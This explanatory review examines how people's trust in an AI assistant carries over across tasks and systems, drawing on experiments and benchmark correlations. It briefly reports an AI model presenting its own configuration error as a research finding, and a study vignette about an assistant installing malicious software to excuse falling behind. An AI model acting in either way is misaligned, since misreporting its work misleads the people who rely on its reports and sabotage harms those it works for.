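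One explanation is that the bedroom lights look better by contrast with living-room lights that keep failing. Lopez and colleagues cite Ross (2008), which found something similar. They also consider whether the students with one voice were simply correcting their trust, which had started at about 46 for lights that never failed. They prefer the system-wide explanation because trust in the good rooms changed when only the living room had got worse.

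The final ratings support the correction interpretation more than the researchers acknowledge. Students in the one-voice group trusted the perfect rooms 44 points more than the bad one, compared with 18 points in the four-voice group. So the group that supposedly treated the house as one system distinguished more sharply between its rooms, and its trust in the perfect rooms was closer to what those rooms deserved. The experiment had no group whose lights all stayed perfect for 60 trials, so we can't tell how much trust rises with practice alone.

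Lopez and colleagues found that students reduced their use only of the faulty living-room function, whatever they said about trust. The number of voices made no significant difference to this pattern. On average, use of the other rooms rose by about 17 points with one voice and fell by about 2 with four. This suggests a difference, but the experiment may have been too small to confirm it, with 41 students in each group and wide variation among them.

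Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons, apart from the voices, why their results differ from those of the gauge and drone experiments. The first is that their students had no time limit, no second task and no penalty for mistakes, and were very sure that they could set the lights themselves. People under pressure may have little choice but to treat the automation as one system. The second reason is experience with the automation. Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, but Lee and Moray's and a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) ran over several days, and these two are among the few that found component-specific trust.

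### A chatbot with one name and one voice

A general-purpose assistant resembles both the single voice in the smart home and Muir and Moray's single component with several functions, where distrust did spread. Both similarities suggest that a student who notices that her assistant has planned a bad itinerary might also trust its grammar and tax advice less.

The direction of the change is harder to predict. She has seen the assistant correct hundreds of commas, so a bungled itinerary might make its grammar look better by contrast, as happened with the bedroom lights. She has no such record for tax, so there she is more like the airline passenger, who knows only about one failure, and her trust is more likely to fall. No experiment described here tested that combination, and people in the gauge studies lost trust even in aids they had seen succeed.

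The smart-home comparison is weak. Setting the lights in a kitchen is the same job as setting them in a bedroom, whereas grammar and tax law require different knowledge. The voice assistant also announced each failure immediately. A chatbot rarely does, so a wrong tax answer can't spread distrust to other tasks until someone notices it.

The app also listed the four rooms separately, and the questionnaire asked about each by name, which may have prompted students to draw distinctions they would not otherwise have made. A chatbot's text box does not list separate functions in this way.

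The gauges, drones and room lights were designed to be independent, so researchers could count any spread of distrust between them as an error. An assistant's answers about travel and tax, however, come from the same model. If a company gave that model four names and four voices, users might judge the four separately, as the students did, and so miss a weakness that all four share. A wrong museum opening time may justify doubt about tax deadlines if the model tends to state outdated facts confidently on both subjects, but it is weak evidence about the model's punctuation.

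## How uneven are current assistants, and how much should trust carry over?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, but the same model can be nearly perfect at one job and unreliable at the next. An assistant's work on one task therefore gives a user some evidence of how well it will do on others, but not enough to judge all its work.

### Strong and weak tasks of the same models

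In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for an average of under $3 each. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

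The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, but they met only 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

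The scores of 98% and 65% aren't directly comparable because the physics test counted correct final answers, while Epoch counted the criteria that each piece of work met. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so marking the work all-or-nothing, like the physics answers, would make the gap much wider. But they had already removed one simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first try.

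Comparing tasks within one test avoids some of these problems. *PHYRD* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, drawn from physics research. It lists 29 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, got full marks on 22 of them. The model got full marks on six of the seven quantum tasks but 2 out of 5 on the seventh. In high-energy physics, it got 7 out of 7 on one task and 2 out of 6 on another. Someone who knew only that the model was good at quantum physics would have had no reason to expect the low score on the seventh quantum task.

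Company figures show similar gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores on advanced mathematics and computer use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for agents that help with AI research. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of whether an agent can follow a 100-page company handbook.

| Model | Stronger result | Weaker result |
|---|---|---|
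| GPT-6 Astra | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test (OpenAI) | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use (OpenAI) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% on physics calculations (Chandra and colleagues) | 52.3% on following the handbook (Surge AI) |
| OpenAI's research agents | 79% on checking training runs (Udinmwen) | 25% on complex code for running trained models (Udinmwen) |

Many of the weaker results come from open-ended work. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better political science studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method,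 and the best attempt achieved only 15% of the improvement from a recent human method.

Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression of agents in physics. In their experience, agents are not good at switching to a simpler problem when the first proves too hard, and agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people may find dull. The researchers did not measure this, and they acknowledge that others' experiences may differ. Hall and Myers also mention analyses in which AI can now direct its own research better than human experts can. Open-endedness is also not the whole explanation, since following a handbook is a fairly well-defined job.

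The remaining weaknesses may be harder for users to spot. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest Claude model is still "jagged" (uneven), but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations. Users can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but they need more knowledge to notice that a competent analysis answers the wrong question.

A capability profile can also go out of date within months. Mantell and Stewart report that in half a year, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience at a complex board game. A user who treated games as one kind of task could have misjudged how well models play either game.

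### Do models that do well on one test do well on the rest?

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied scores on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The main analysis used 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model could appear more than once. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

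Zhu then found that the single scale that best captured the differences between the configurations accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Psychologists find a similar pattern in human test results and call the shared component a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a general factor that explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. But its data come from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's, so the two results aren't fully independent.

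Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so many skills will rise together in a sample that covers several generations. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to rule out the possibility of no reduction. Zhu also describes Ryan Kearns's study of a different leaderboard, where the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he adjusted for model size.

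A student choosing between assistants that came out in the same month already knows that none of them is an old model, so she learns less from good performance on one task than she would if she didn't know their ages.

Some pairs of skills are also much less correlated than the average pair. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variation across 19 models and five tests. But scores on HumanEval, which tests programming, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.04. The paper's minimum for each such comparison was five models, so that figure could be far off.

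Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that a single number for each model predicted most of its scores well. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness". Models with this pattern, which is common among Claude models, are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Zhu notes that other studies have found three or even eight factors, depending partly on their rule for when a factor counts.

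Recent models partly fit the Claudiness pattern. Jaeho Lee compares them in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, using Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.1, a Claude model, scores 167 for software engineering and GPT-6 Astra scores 164, although GPT-6 Astra leads overall and has the record for mathematics. On Surge AI's test of visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra gets 71% and Fable 5.1 gets 46.2%. But Opus 5.5, also a Claude model, gets 66.3%, so a user can't safely assume that every Claude model is bad at visual reasoning.

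These extra patterns improve prediction a little. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other 11. For the four benchmarks of professional work, a model's average on the other tests explained 77% of the variation between models, and using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. The average is therefore a good guide to which model will do better on a new test.

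### A high correlation does not mean equal skill

The correlations come from comparing models, but a user with one assistant usually wants to know how often it will be right on her current task. Three invented models show how much the two measures can differ.

| Model | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% |
| Second | 75% | 45% |
| Third | 90% | 60% |

The models' scores on A and B are perfectly correlated, but every model scores 30 points lower on B. If a user learns that her assistant gets 90% on A, she has good evidence that it is better than the other two at B, but poor evidence that it is good at B. If she assumes it will also get 90% on B, she will overestimate it by 30 points, because it will be wrong four times in ten.

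A study of general factors can't detect this gap. Zhu rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread before looking for factors, because the benchmarks use different units (one uses Elo ratings, for example). After rescaling, the third invented model would score one standard deviation above average on both tasks, and its 30-point gap would disappear. A general factor that explains 79% of the variation is therefore compatible with models being excellent at some tasks and very poor at others.

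Scores on two tasks can also be uncorrelated across models even when every model does well on both. Suppose four models score 90% and 90%, 90% and 94%, 94% and 90%, and 94% and 94% on tasks A and B. The correlation is zero, so a model's score on A doesn't help predict whether it will beat the others on B. But a user who expects about 92% on B will be within two points whichever model she has.

Freelance work is a real example of a large gap between relative and absolute skill. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on commissioned projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines its main score as the share of projects on which judges found the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, according to the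 newsletter Import AI (2026). The best score had been 2.5% in October 2025. Fable 5's score was about twice as high as its nearest rival's, but a client who gave it a project would still most likely have got worse work than a professional's.

Epoch AI's November test of newer models supports the same point about general ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models, including the two that top Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A high place on the index is a reason to choose one of those two over the other four, but not to accept their work unread.

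### Do models fail where people would?

In software, users can to some extent predict an assistant's weak spots by asking what they would struggle with themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures tasks by how long they take people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews METR's finding that the length of task that models complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also cites an analysis of METR's data in which the tasks that models complete 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long as those they complete half the time. So, within METR's mostly technical tasks, the ones that take people longer tend to be harder for models.

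Elsewhere the match has been poor. Margondai and colleagues give the example of GAIA, a set of questions that people find conceptually simple. When it appeared in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. On the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, people succeeded in 62% of attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, while leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. These scores are now out of date. Later agents did much better on GAIA, and OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series.

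The physics results go the other way, since GPT-6 Astra nearly always succeeds at calculations that take a world expert most of a day. The one problem it missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever writes such a problem has information that the solver lacks, so people might well find it hard too. Difficulty for people is therefore some guide to difficulty for models, but users can't apply it to every subject.

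Models seem to have difficulty with some of the same tasks. PHYRD lists the scores of five models from different developers. All five got full marks on two tasks, and none did on five others. Still, DeepSeek v4 Pro, which scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on nine tasks, scored higher on the two where GPT-5.6 Sol did worst.

### The formula for reasonable carryover

How much should a user change her expectations on task B after learning how well an assistant does on task A? Suppose she is unsure of both accuracies and her beliefs about them are jointly normal. That means, roughly, that each follows a bell curve and that the two are related along a straight line. If she then learns that the accuracy on A is *a*, her expected accuracy on B should be:

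mean(B) + r × (sd(B) / sd(A)) × (a − mean(A))

Here mean(A) and mean(B) are the accuracies she expected beforehand, and sd(A) and sd(B) are the standard deviations of her beliefs about them. r is the correlation she thinks the two accuracies have across the assistants she might have.

The formula comes from splitting the accuracy on B into a part that rises with A, k × A, and a remainder, B − k × A. The remainder is uncorrelated with A only when k is r × sd(B) / sd(A). With jointly normal beliefs, the remainder is then also independent of A, so learning A should not change what she expects of the remainder. Her expectation for B therefore moves by k points for every point by which A differs from what she expected.

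Suppose both means are 75%, both spreads are equal, and the assistant turns out to be 95% accurate on A, 20 points better than she expected. If r is 0, she should still expect 75% on B. If r is 0.3, she should expect 75 + 0.3 × 20, or 81%. If r is 0.9, she should expect 93%. If the assistant is instead 55% accurate on A, she should expect 69% on B if r is 0.3 and 57% if r is 0.9.

But she usually has only a handful of answers to go on, not the exact accuracy. Suppose her 75% estimate for A has a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes it about as firm as if she had already seen 18 answers. If she now sees 19 right answers out of 20, she should raise her estimate to about 86%, not 95%. Only that smaller rise should affect what she expects on B.

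| Correlation r | Expected on B after 19 of 20 right on A | After 190 of 200 right on A | If accuracy on A is known to be 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 80.5% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 84.5% | 91.5% | 93% |

Even these figures are calculated as if each answer were separate evidence, but answers in one conversation often share a mistake. In the physics test, the model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it. Chandra and colleagues attribute the difference largely to one sign error early in a set of linked problems, which spread to the others. Five wrong answers that follow from one error provide little more evidence than one wrong answer, and the same is true of right answers to nearly identical questions.

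### Which numbers should a user put in?

The research on general factors gives a rough idea of r. If r is 0.79, Zhu's average, the user in the example should expect about 91% on B once she knows that the assistant gets 95% on A. If r is 0.48, Kearns's adjusted figure, she should expect about 85%. If her tasks were as unrelated as programming and general knowledge seemed to be in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, she should expect about 76%. These correlations come from benchmarks, not from comparing grammar and tax directly.

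How much assistants vary on each task can matter as much as the correlation between tasks. If they vary twice as much on B as on A and r is 0.3, the expected accuracy on B rises to 87%, compared with 81% if the spreads were equal. With r at 0.9, the formula would give 111%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the assumption that beliefs are normally distributed fails near the top of the scale, where many current models score on the easier tests.

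High scores cause a further problem for the student who judges her assistant by its grammar. Suppose that nearly all current assistants get about 95% of grammar corrections right and that she knows this. If hers also gets 95%, it has done as well as she expected, so the last part of the formula is zero whatever r is. If she would expect any current assistant to get 50% of tax answers right, she should expect 50% from hers too, even after hundreds of correct commas.

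A newcomer who expected only 75% on grammar learns something about assistants in general as well as about her own, so she can reasonably become more hopeful about its work on tax. An experienced user who sees the same grammar results has less reason to change her mind.

For most users, the hardest number to supply is mean(B), the average score of assistants of this kind on the new task. Experience with another task can only adjust it. A user with tax questions could estimate it from published tests of such questions, or by asking the assistant a few questions whose answers she already knows. In the example of the three models, a user who knew that the average on B was 45% would correctly estimate 60% for the best one, because the formula adds 15 points to 45 rather than to 75.

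A full reset of trust between tasks, which Biswas and colleagues treat as rational, corresponds to an r of 0, and no pair of benchmarks in Zhu's data had an r of 0. But carrying 95% over unchanged is right as a general rule only in special cases, such as when assistants' scores on the two tasks are perfectly correlated and have the same average and spread.

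## How much does experience on one task change expectations on the next?

When people switch to a new task with the same assistant, they seem to carry over part of their opinion of it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, for every 10 points higher people's belief in the assistant was at the end of one task, their expectation at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. Estimates from other analyses of the same data range from almost nothing to more than 4 points. They differ mainly because some people expect a lot of an AI whatever it does, and it is hard to separate their optimism from the effect of experience.

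### Thirty questions with one assistant

The participants were 240 American adults with an average age of 42. Each worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks of ten questions, for a total of 7,200 trials. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a one-day travel itinerary, and answered questions about pictures using everyday knowledge. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and randomly assigned each person to one of the six possible task orders.

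The researchers chose these percentages so that participants could easily tell them apart, and they don't describe any real chatbot. On a question with two possible answers, 30% accuracy is worse than tossing a coin, so people who started with grammar first used an unusually bad assistant.

Before each task, participants said how likely the assistant was to get the next question right, from 0 to 100. On each question, they either answered for themselves or let the assistant answer for them. Then they saw the assistant's answer, their own if they had given one, and the correct one, and said again how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. The researchers could therefore compare each person's last belief about one task with their first belief about the next. With two switches per person, they had 480 such pairs, and they fitted this equation:

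expectation at the start of the new task = 0.296 × belief at the end of the last task + adjustments for the task, its position and the person

Suppose one participant finishes the grammar task believing that the assistant is right 85% of the time, and another finishes it believing 45%. The equation predicts that the first participant's estimate at the start of the travel task will be about 12 points higher, because 40 × 0.296 is 11.8. A simpler version, which pools everyone's answers without adjusting for the person, has a slope of 0.432 and predicts a gap of about 17 points.

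Biswas and colleagues treat any slope above zero as irrational. By the formula in the previous section, however, a slope of 0.3 is right for tasks with a correlation of 0.3, if assistants vary about equally on both. The average correlation between benchmarks is higher than that, so the participants may have carried over too little. The scripted assistant's skills didn't follow the usual pattern, but the participants couldn't have known that.

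Participants also seem to have had little idea which tasks the assistant would do well. Among people who had finished the previous task with the same belief about the assistant, average starting expectations for travel and for pictures were at most 3 points lower than for grammar. The assistant was actually 30 points better at travel than at grammar, and 60 points better at pictures than at grammar.

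### Experience or optimism?

A positive slope can appear even if nobody carries anything over. Suppose Ann starts every task expecting an AI to score 80%, and Ben starts every task expecting 50%. The AI does rather badly at grammar, so Ann's expectation falls to 75% and Ben's to 45%. When they begin the travel task, both return to their usual starting expectations. Ann finished grammar 30 points above Ben and starts travel 30 points above him, so a line plotting their starting expectations for travel against their final expectations for grammar has a slope of 1, even though neither carried anything over.

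The experiment had many people like Ann and Ben. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with starting beliefs about 8 points higher. The main equation gives each person their own baseline, but this removes only part of the problem because it assumes that baselines are unrelated to how people finished the previous task. Ann finished high because her baseline was high. In another check, the researchers added AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking to the equation, and the slope stayed at 0.297. They did not add general trust in automation, which seems the more obvious choice.

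A stricter method compares people only with themselves, to test whether Ann starts a task higher than usual when she has just finished one higher than usual. An appendix to the paper reports a slope of 0.041, too small to distinguish from zero. With that slope, the 40-point gap in the example would predict a difference of less than 2 points.

But this method probably gives too low an estimate when each person switches tasks only twice. Suppose Ben happens to start his second task at 70, which is high for him. That raises the belief he finishes it with and makes the start of his third task look low by comparison, even if he has carried something over. A high finish therefore tends to be followed by an apparent drop, which lowers the estimate. The pooled figure of 0.432 is probably too high and 0.041 too low, which leaves a wide range between them.

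### What the assistant's actual record did

Participants' beliefs about the assistant depended partly on temperament, but their first task was assigned at random. Comparing participants by what the assistant had just done, rather than by what they thought of it, therefore gives a less biased estimate of the causal effect.

The paper's text reports both that the assistant's accuracy on the previous task had no significant effect on expectations for the next one and that accuracy did predict those expectations. The appendix tables show that these results come from different equations. The text describes the first result as coming from "substituting" accuracy for belief, but the equation in the table includes both, and accuracy has a nonsignificant slope of 0.018. The second equation includes accuracy without the old belief, and the slope is 0.088, clearly above zero.

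The two results fit together if accuracy works by changing beliefs. A participant who sees nine right answers out of ten comes to think well of the assistant and so expects more of it on the next task. If the researchers then compare only people who finished with the same belief, they remove the effect accuracy had through that belief. The people being compared also probably differ in optimism. Someone who still rates the assistant at 70 after seeing it fail seven times in ten is probably an optimist, who would start the next task with high expectations anyway. So the 0.018 figure doesn't show that people ignored the assistant's record.

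With a slope of 0.088, doing a 90% task first instead of a 30% task raises expectations on the next task by about 5 points, or about 3 to 8 points allowing for sampling error.

| What the analysis compares | Slope | Predicted difference on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Final beliefs, all answers pooled | 0.432 | 17 points, for beliefs of 85 and 45 |
| Final beliefs, with an adjustment for each person | 0.296 | 12 points, for beliefs of 85 and 45 |
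| Final beliefs, each person compared only with themselves | 0.041 (not significant) | 2 points, for beliefs of 85 and 45 |
| Assistant's accuracy on the previous task | 0.088 | 5 points, for accuracies of 90% and 30% |
| The same accuracy, among people with equal final beliefs | 0.018 (not significant) | 1 point, for accuracies of 90% and 30% |

Even the 5-point figure may reflect differences between the tasks other than accuracy. Each task had only one level of accuracy, so everyone who came from a 90% task had been answering questions about pictures. If pictures put people in a better mood than grammar, that effect would appear in the regression as an effect of accuracy.

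The third task makes the figure even harder to interpret, because by then everyone had done both of the others. Among people who finished with travel, half had seen the assistant fail at grammar and then succeed with pictures, and half had seen the reverse. If they gave both experiences equal weight, the two groups would begin travel with the same expectation, which would appear in the regression as no carryover. Half of the 480 observations come from the third task. They mainly show whether the latest task affects expectations more than the one before it, so the effect of a single good or bad experience could be larger than 5 points.

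Biswas and colleagues argue that each participant had to experience several levels of accuracy, because otherwise nobody could trace how beliefs carry over from one task to the next. That is a good reason to give everyone all three levels, but not to make grammar the low-accuracy task every time. If some participants had used an assistant that was good at grammar and bad with pictures, the researchers could have separated the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task.

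### Learning at half speed

Within each task, participants changed their expectations about half as much as Bayes' rule required. The researchers calculated the required change by asking participants, before each task, what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. For example, someone who starts at 60 and says she would move to 64 after a right answer or 54 after a wrong one is treating her 60 as if it rested on nine earlier answers. If the assistant then gets the first question right, she should move to 64 under Bayes' rule, but a participant who moved at the average rate would go only to about 62.

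Participants changed their expectations by an estimated 0.52 of the Bayesian step, though noise may explain some of the shortfall. The researchers discarded nonsensical answers to hypothetical questions, such as expecting more of the assistant after a mistake than after a success. Their strictest rules left only 3,430 usable changes of belief, but looser rules gave similar estimates of 0.47 to 0.49. Some of the remaining answers were probably inaccurate too, and the resulting random error in the predicted steps would make participants look slower to learn than they were.

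Slow learning makes carryover last longer. Suppose two people begin a task with expectations of the assistant that are 12 points apart, and each gives their starting expectation the weight of nine answers. They then see the same ten answers, with immediate feedback on each. By Bayes' rule, the gap should shrink to about 6 points. If both people adjust only half as much as they should, about 9 points remain, so the ten answers remove only about a quarter of the original gap.

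### From belief to delegation

People who expected more of the assistant delegated more questions to it. The relationship is clear but modest. A belief 12 points higher multiplies the odds of delegating by about 1.24, so someone who would otherwise have delegated half the time would do so about 55% of the time. With the 5-point difference in belief that followed from the assistant's actual record, that person would delegate about 52% of the time.

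The task mattered more. When participants stated the same belief about the assistant, their odds of delegating a picture question were about three times their odds of delegating a grammar question. This may be because they felt surer of their own grammar, since participants who were more confident in themselves delegated less than others with the same belief about the assistant.

These changes are small, but they can still affect what people do. A user who asks an assistant hundreds of questions will make a few more bad decisions if her expectations are off by 5 points, and some of those decisions could have serious consequences. In this experiment, though, carryover influenced delegation less than the choice of task did.

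### When one kind of question goes wrong

An earlier paper, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), tested carryover within a single AI by making it fail at only one type of question. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned the result.

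In one version, the questions were a mix of trivia and mathematics, each labelled by type. Partway through, the AI gave a run of wrong answers with high confidence on only one type. Afterwards, people's bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over to questions where nothing had gone wrong. People still distinguished between the two types, betting an average of 5.0 cents on the affected type and 5.4 cents on the other.

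The 56% that carried over in this game isn't directly comparable with the slopes from the three-task experiment. Players could bet that the AI was wrong as well as that it was right, so a smaller bet means they felt less able to judge its answers, not necessarily that they expected more errors. The AI also displayed its confidence in the same way for both types of question, so a player who had just seen it show 90% confidence in several wrong sums had some reason to give less weight to the same figure on a trivia question.

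Mixing the questions in the betting game may also have helped distrust spread. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants finished one task, went through a tutorial and were then asked what they expected of the assistant on the next, and each of these steps helped separate the two tasks. In the betting game, only a label separated a sum from a trivia question. That is closer to how people use a chatbot, although a chatbot doesn't label the questions.

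### From one AI to another

A bad experience with one AI can also lower expectations of others. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, tested this in a survey experiment involving several tasks and unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people were less willing to use the other algorithms after one performed badly. Richardson and colleagues propose "human-AI collective efficacy" as the explanation, which is roughly a person's belief in what people and AI can achieve together. If one bad algorithm weakens that belief, a person may avoid a second one even if they don't think it is less accurate.

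Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 people, mostly about government benefits. In one, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost nearly half of her home care after a recalculation. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. A sample of people who worked or had trained in technology gave almost the same ratings for a similar case.

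The researchers think this happens because people see algorithms as much alike. To test this, they told some participants that different states used different contractors, so the algorithms had very little in common. The difference between algorithms and people then almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45, compared with 5.28 against 4.39 without this information). It also disappeared when participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision.

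These results fit the idea that carryover is reasonable quite well, since participants generalised less once they heard that the systems differed. Their mistake, if they made one, was assuming that algorithms built by different contractors are nearly interchangeable. However, the study's wording was very heavy-handed, so participants may have guessed what answer the researchers wanted.

The experiments also lacked a group that read about no failure, so they don't show how much the news changed people's expectations. People expected more mistakes from a second algorithm than from a second person, but some of that difference could have existed before they read the article. A general dislike of algorithms can't explain all of it, because that dislike should have persisted after people received the information about contractors. Parents who read about an algorithm's failure also said they would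 be less likely to apply for family benefits, if they needed them, than parents who read about a person's failure.

Manoli and colleagues studied moral judgements instead. Participants read about an assistant at work that either installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind or installed ordinary software. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely that assistant and others of its kind were to do various immoral things. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the bad act than after the ordinary one.

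| Who misbehaved | Group that participants also rated | Rise for the individual | Rise for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot assistant | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| A human assistant | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 |
| An AI called Ezal | All AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 |
| A person called Ezal | All humans | 2.88 | 0.10 |

With a narrow group, suspicion spread from one assistant to the rest for both humans and chatbots, and the difference between them was not significant. With a broad group, however, one bad AI harmed the reputation of AIs in general, while one bad person had no detectable effect on the reputation of humans in general. The size of the group may not be the only cause, because the second pair of scenarios also gave the assistant a name and asked everyone to rate both humans and AIs.

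Prior experience could explain what Manoli and colleagues call a double standard. Even after the ordinary act, participants rated humans in general at 4.05 for immoral behaviour and AIs at 2.51. Participants have known many people, some of them dishonest, so one more story about a dishonest colleague adds almost nothing to what they know. They have much less experience of AIs, so one story can reasonably change their view more. The researchers also mention this lack of experience as a possible reason.

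Judging a chatbot's morals is also different from trusting its answers. Someone could decide that chatbots are capable of sabotage and still believe they are good at spelling.

When people lose trust in an expert, they may not lose trust in the AI that supports the expert. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a human expert who had AI support. When the expert failed, participants trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI did not fall detectably. The study didn't test whether the two effects differed, so it is only weak evidence that the failure reduced trust in the AI less than trust in the expert.

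### Do failures spread further than successes?

These experiments can't settle whether failures carry over more than successes do. The articles about benefits described only failures. Manoli and colleagues note that their stories contained no morally good acts by an AI. In the betting game, the AI sometimes gave right answers with low confidence, and these also reduced people's bets, though less than confident mistakes did. None of the three tested whether unexpectedly good performance or behavior by an AI on one task raises people's expectations elsewhere.

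These studies also don't show how people react to the mistakes of a live language model. The two experiments with a single assistant used scripted answers, and the studies of benefits and sabotage used written stories. Biswas and colleagues had good reason to use a script, since a live model's accuracy varies with the wording of a request and can't be held at exactly 60%. Dhuliawala and colleagues also had to invent questions with fictional premises, because participants had looked up the answers to real ones. But a scripted assistant can't reproduce a long conversation in which the user corrects the model and it tries again. A user might forgive a mistake that the model fixes at once, and then carry less distrust into her next request.

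The three-task experiment includes both good and bad experiences, with accuracy ranging from 90% down to 30%. Its main equation fits one straight line to all of them, which assumes that a one-point gain in belief carries over as much as a one-point loss. The data could be used to check this assumption, because a third of the participants began with travel and their starting beliefs provide a baseline. Comparing them with people who did travel right after grammar, or right after pictures, would show whether the bad experience or the good one changes expectations more. Biswas and colleagues do not report this comparison.

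A comparison of how much failures and successes change expectations has to allow for how surprising each experience was. A participant who expects the assistant to be right 65% of the time is 35 points too optimistic about its grammar but only 25 points too pessimistic about its answers on pictures. The failures would therefore change her expectations more than the successes, even if she gave both equal weight.

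## Which tasks do people treat as alike?

When people see an AI succeed or fail at one task, they mainly change what they expect of it on tasks that seem to need the same knowledge or kind of action. After a single answer from a language model, they rarely change their expectations for an unrelated question. But in experiments where people deal with one assistant or adviser for longer, their opinion of it carries over to a wider range of tasks, sometimes including ones that have nothing in common with the first.

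### From one answer to the next question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these judgements the human generalization function. It takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and returns a person's estimate of how likely the model is to answer the second question correctly. For example, if the student learns that her assistant got a museum's opening hours wrong, the function gives her new estimate of how likely it is to be right about tax on her scholarship.

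The researchers measured this with an online survey, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, on topics ranging from chemistry and law to logic puzzles. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely a large language model was to get it right. Then they saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions. The researchers never named a model.

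When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, respondents usually left their estimate unchanged, so they describe the function as sparse. Most random pairs have little in common. If all 79 tasks had the same number of questions, only about one pair in 79 would come from a single task.

The researchers looked for pairs that changed people's beliefs, because unchanged estimates would have revealed little about when people generalise. Over seven stages, they repeatedly trained a program on the answers so far and drew most of the next pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. They kept a final 492 pairs for testing, each judged by at least eight people, which brought the total to 18,972 examples. Beliefs changed for 43% of the test pairs, but because of how the researchers chose those pairs, the figure doesn't show how often people generalise in everyday use.

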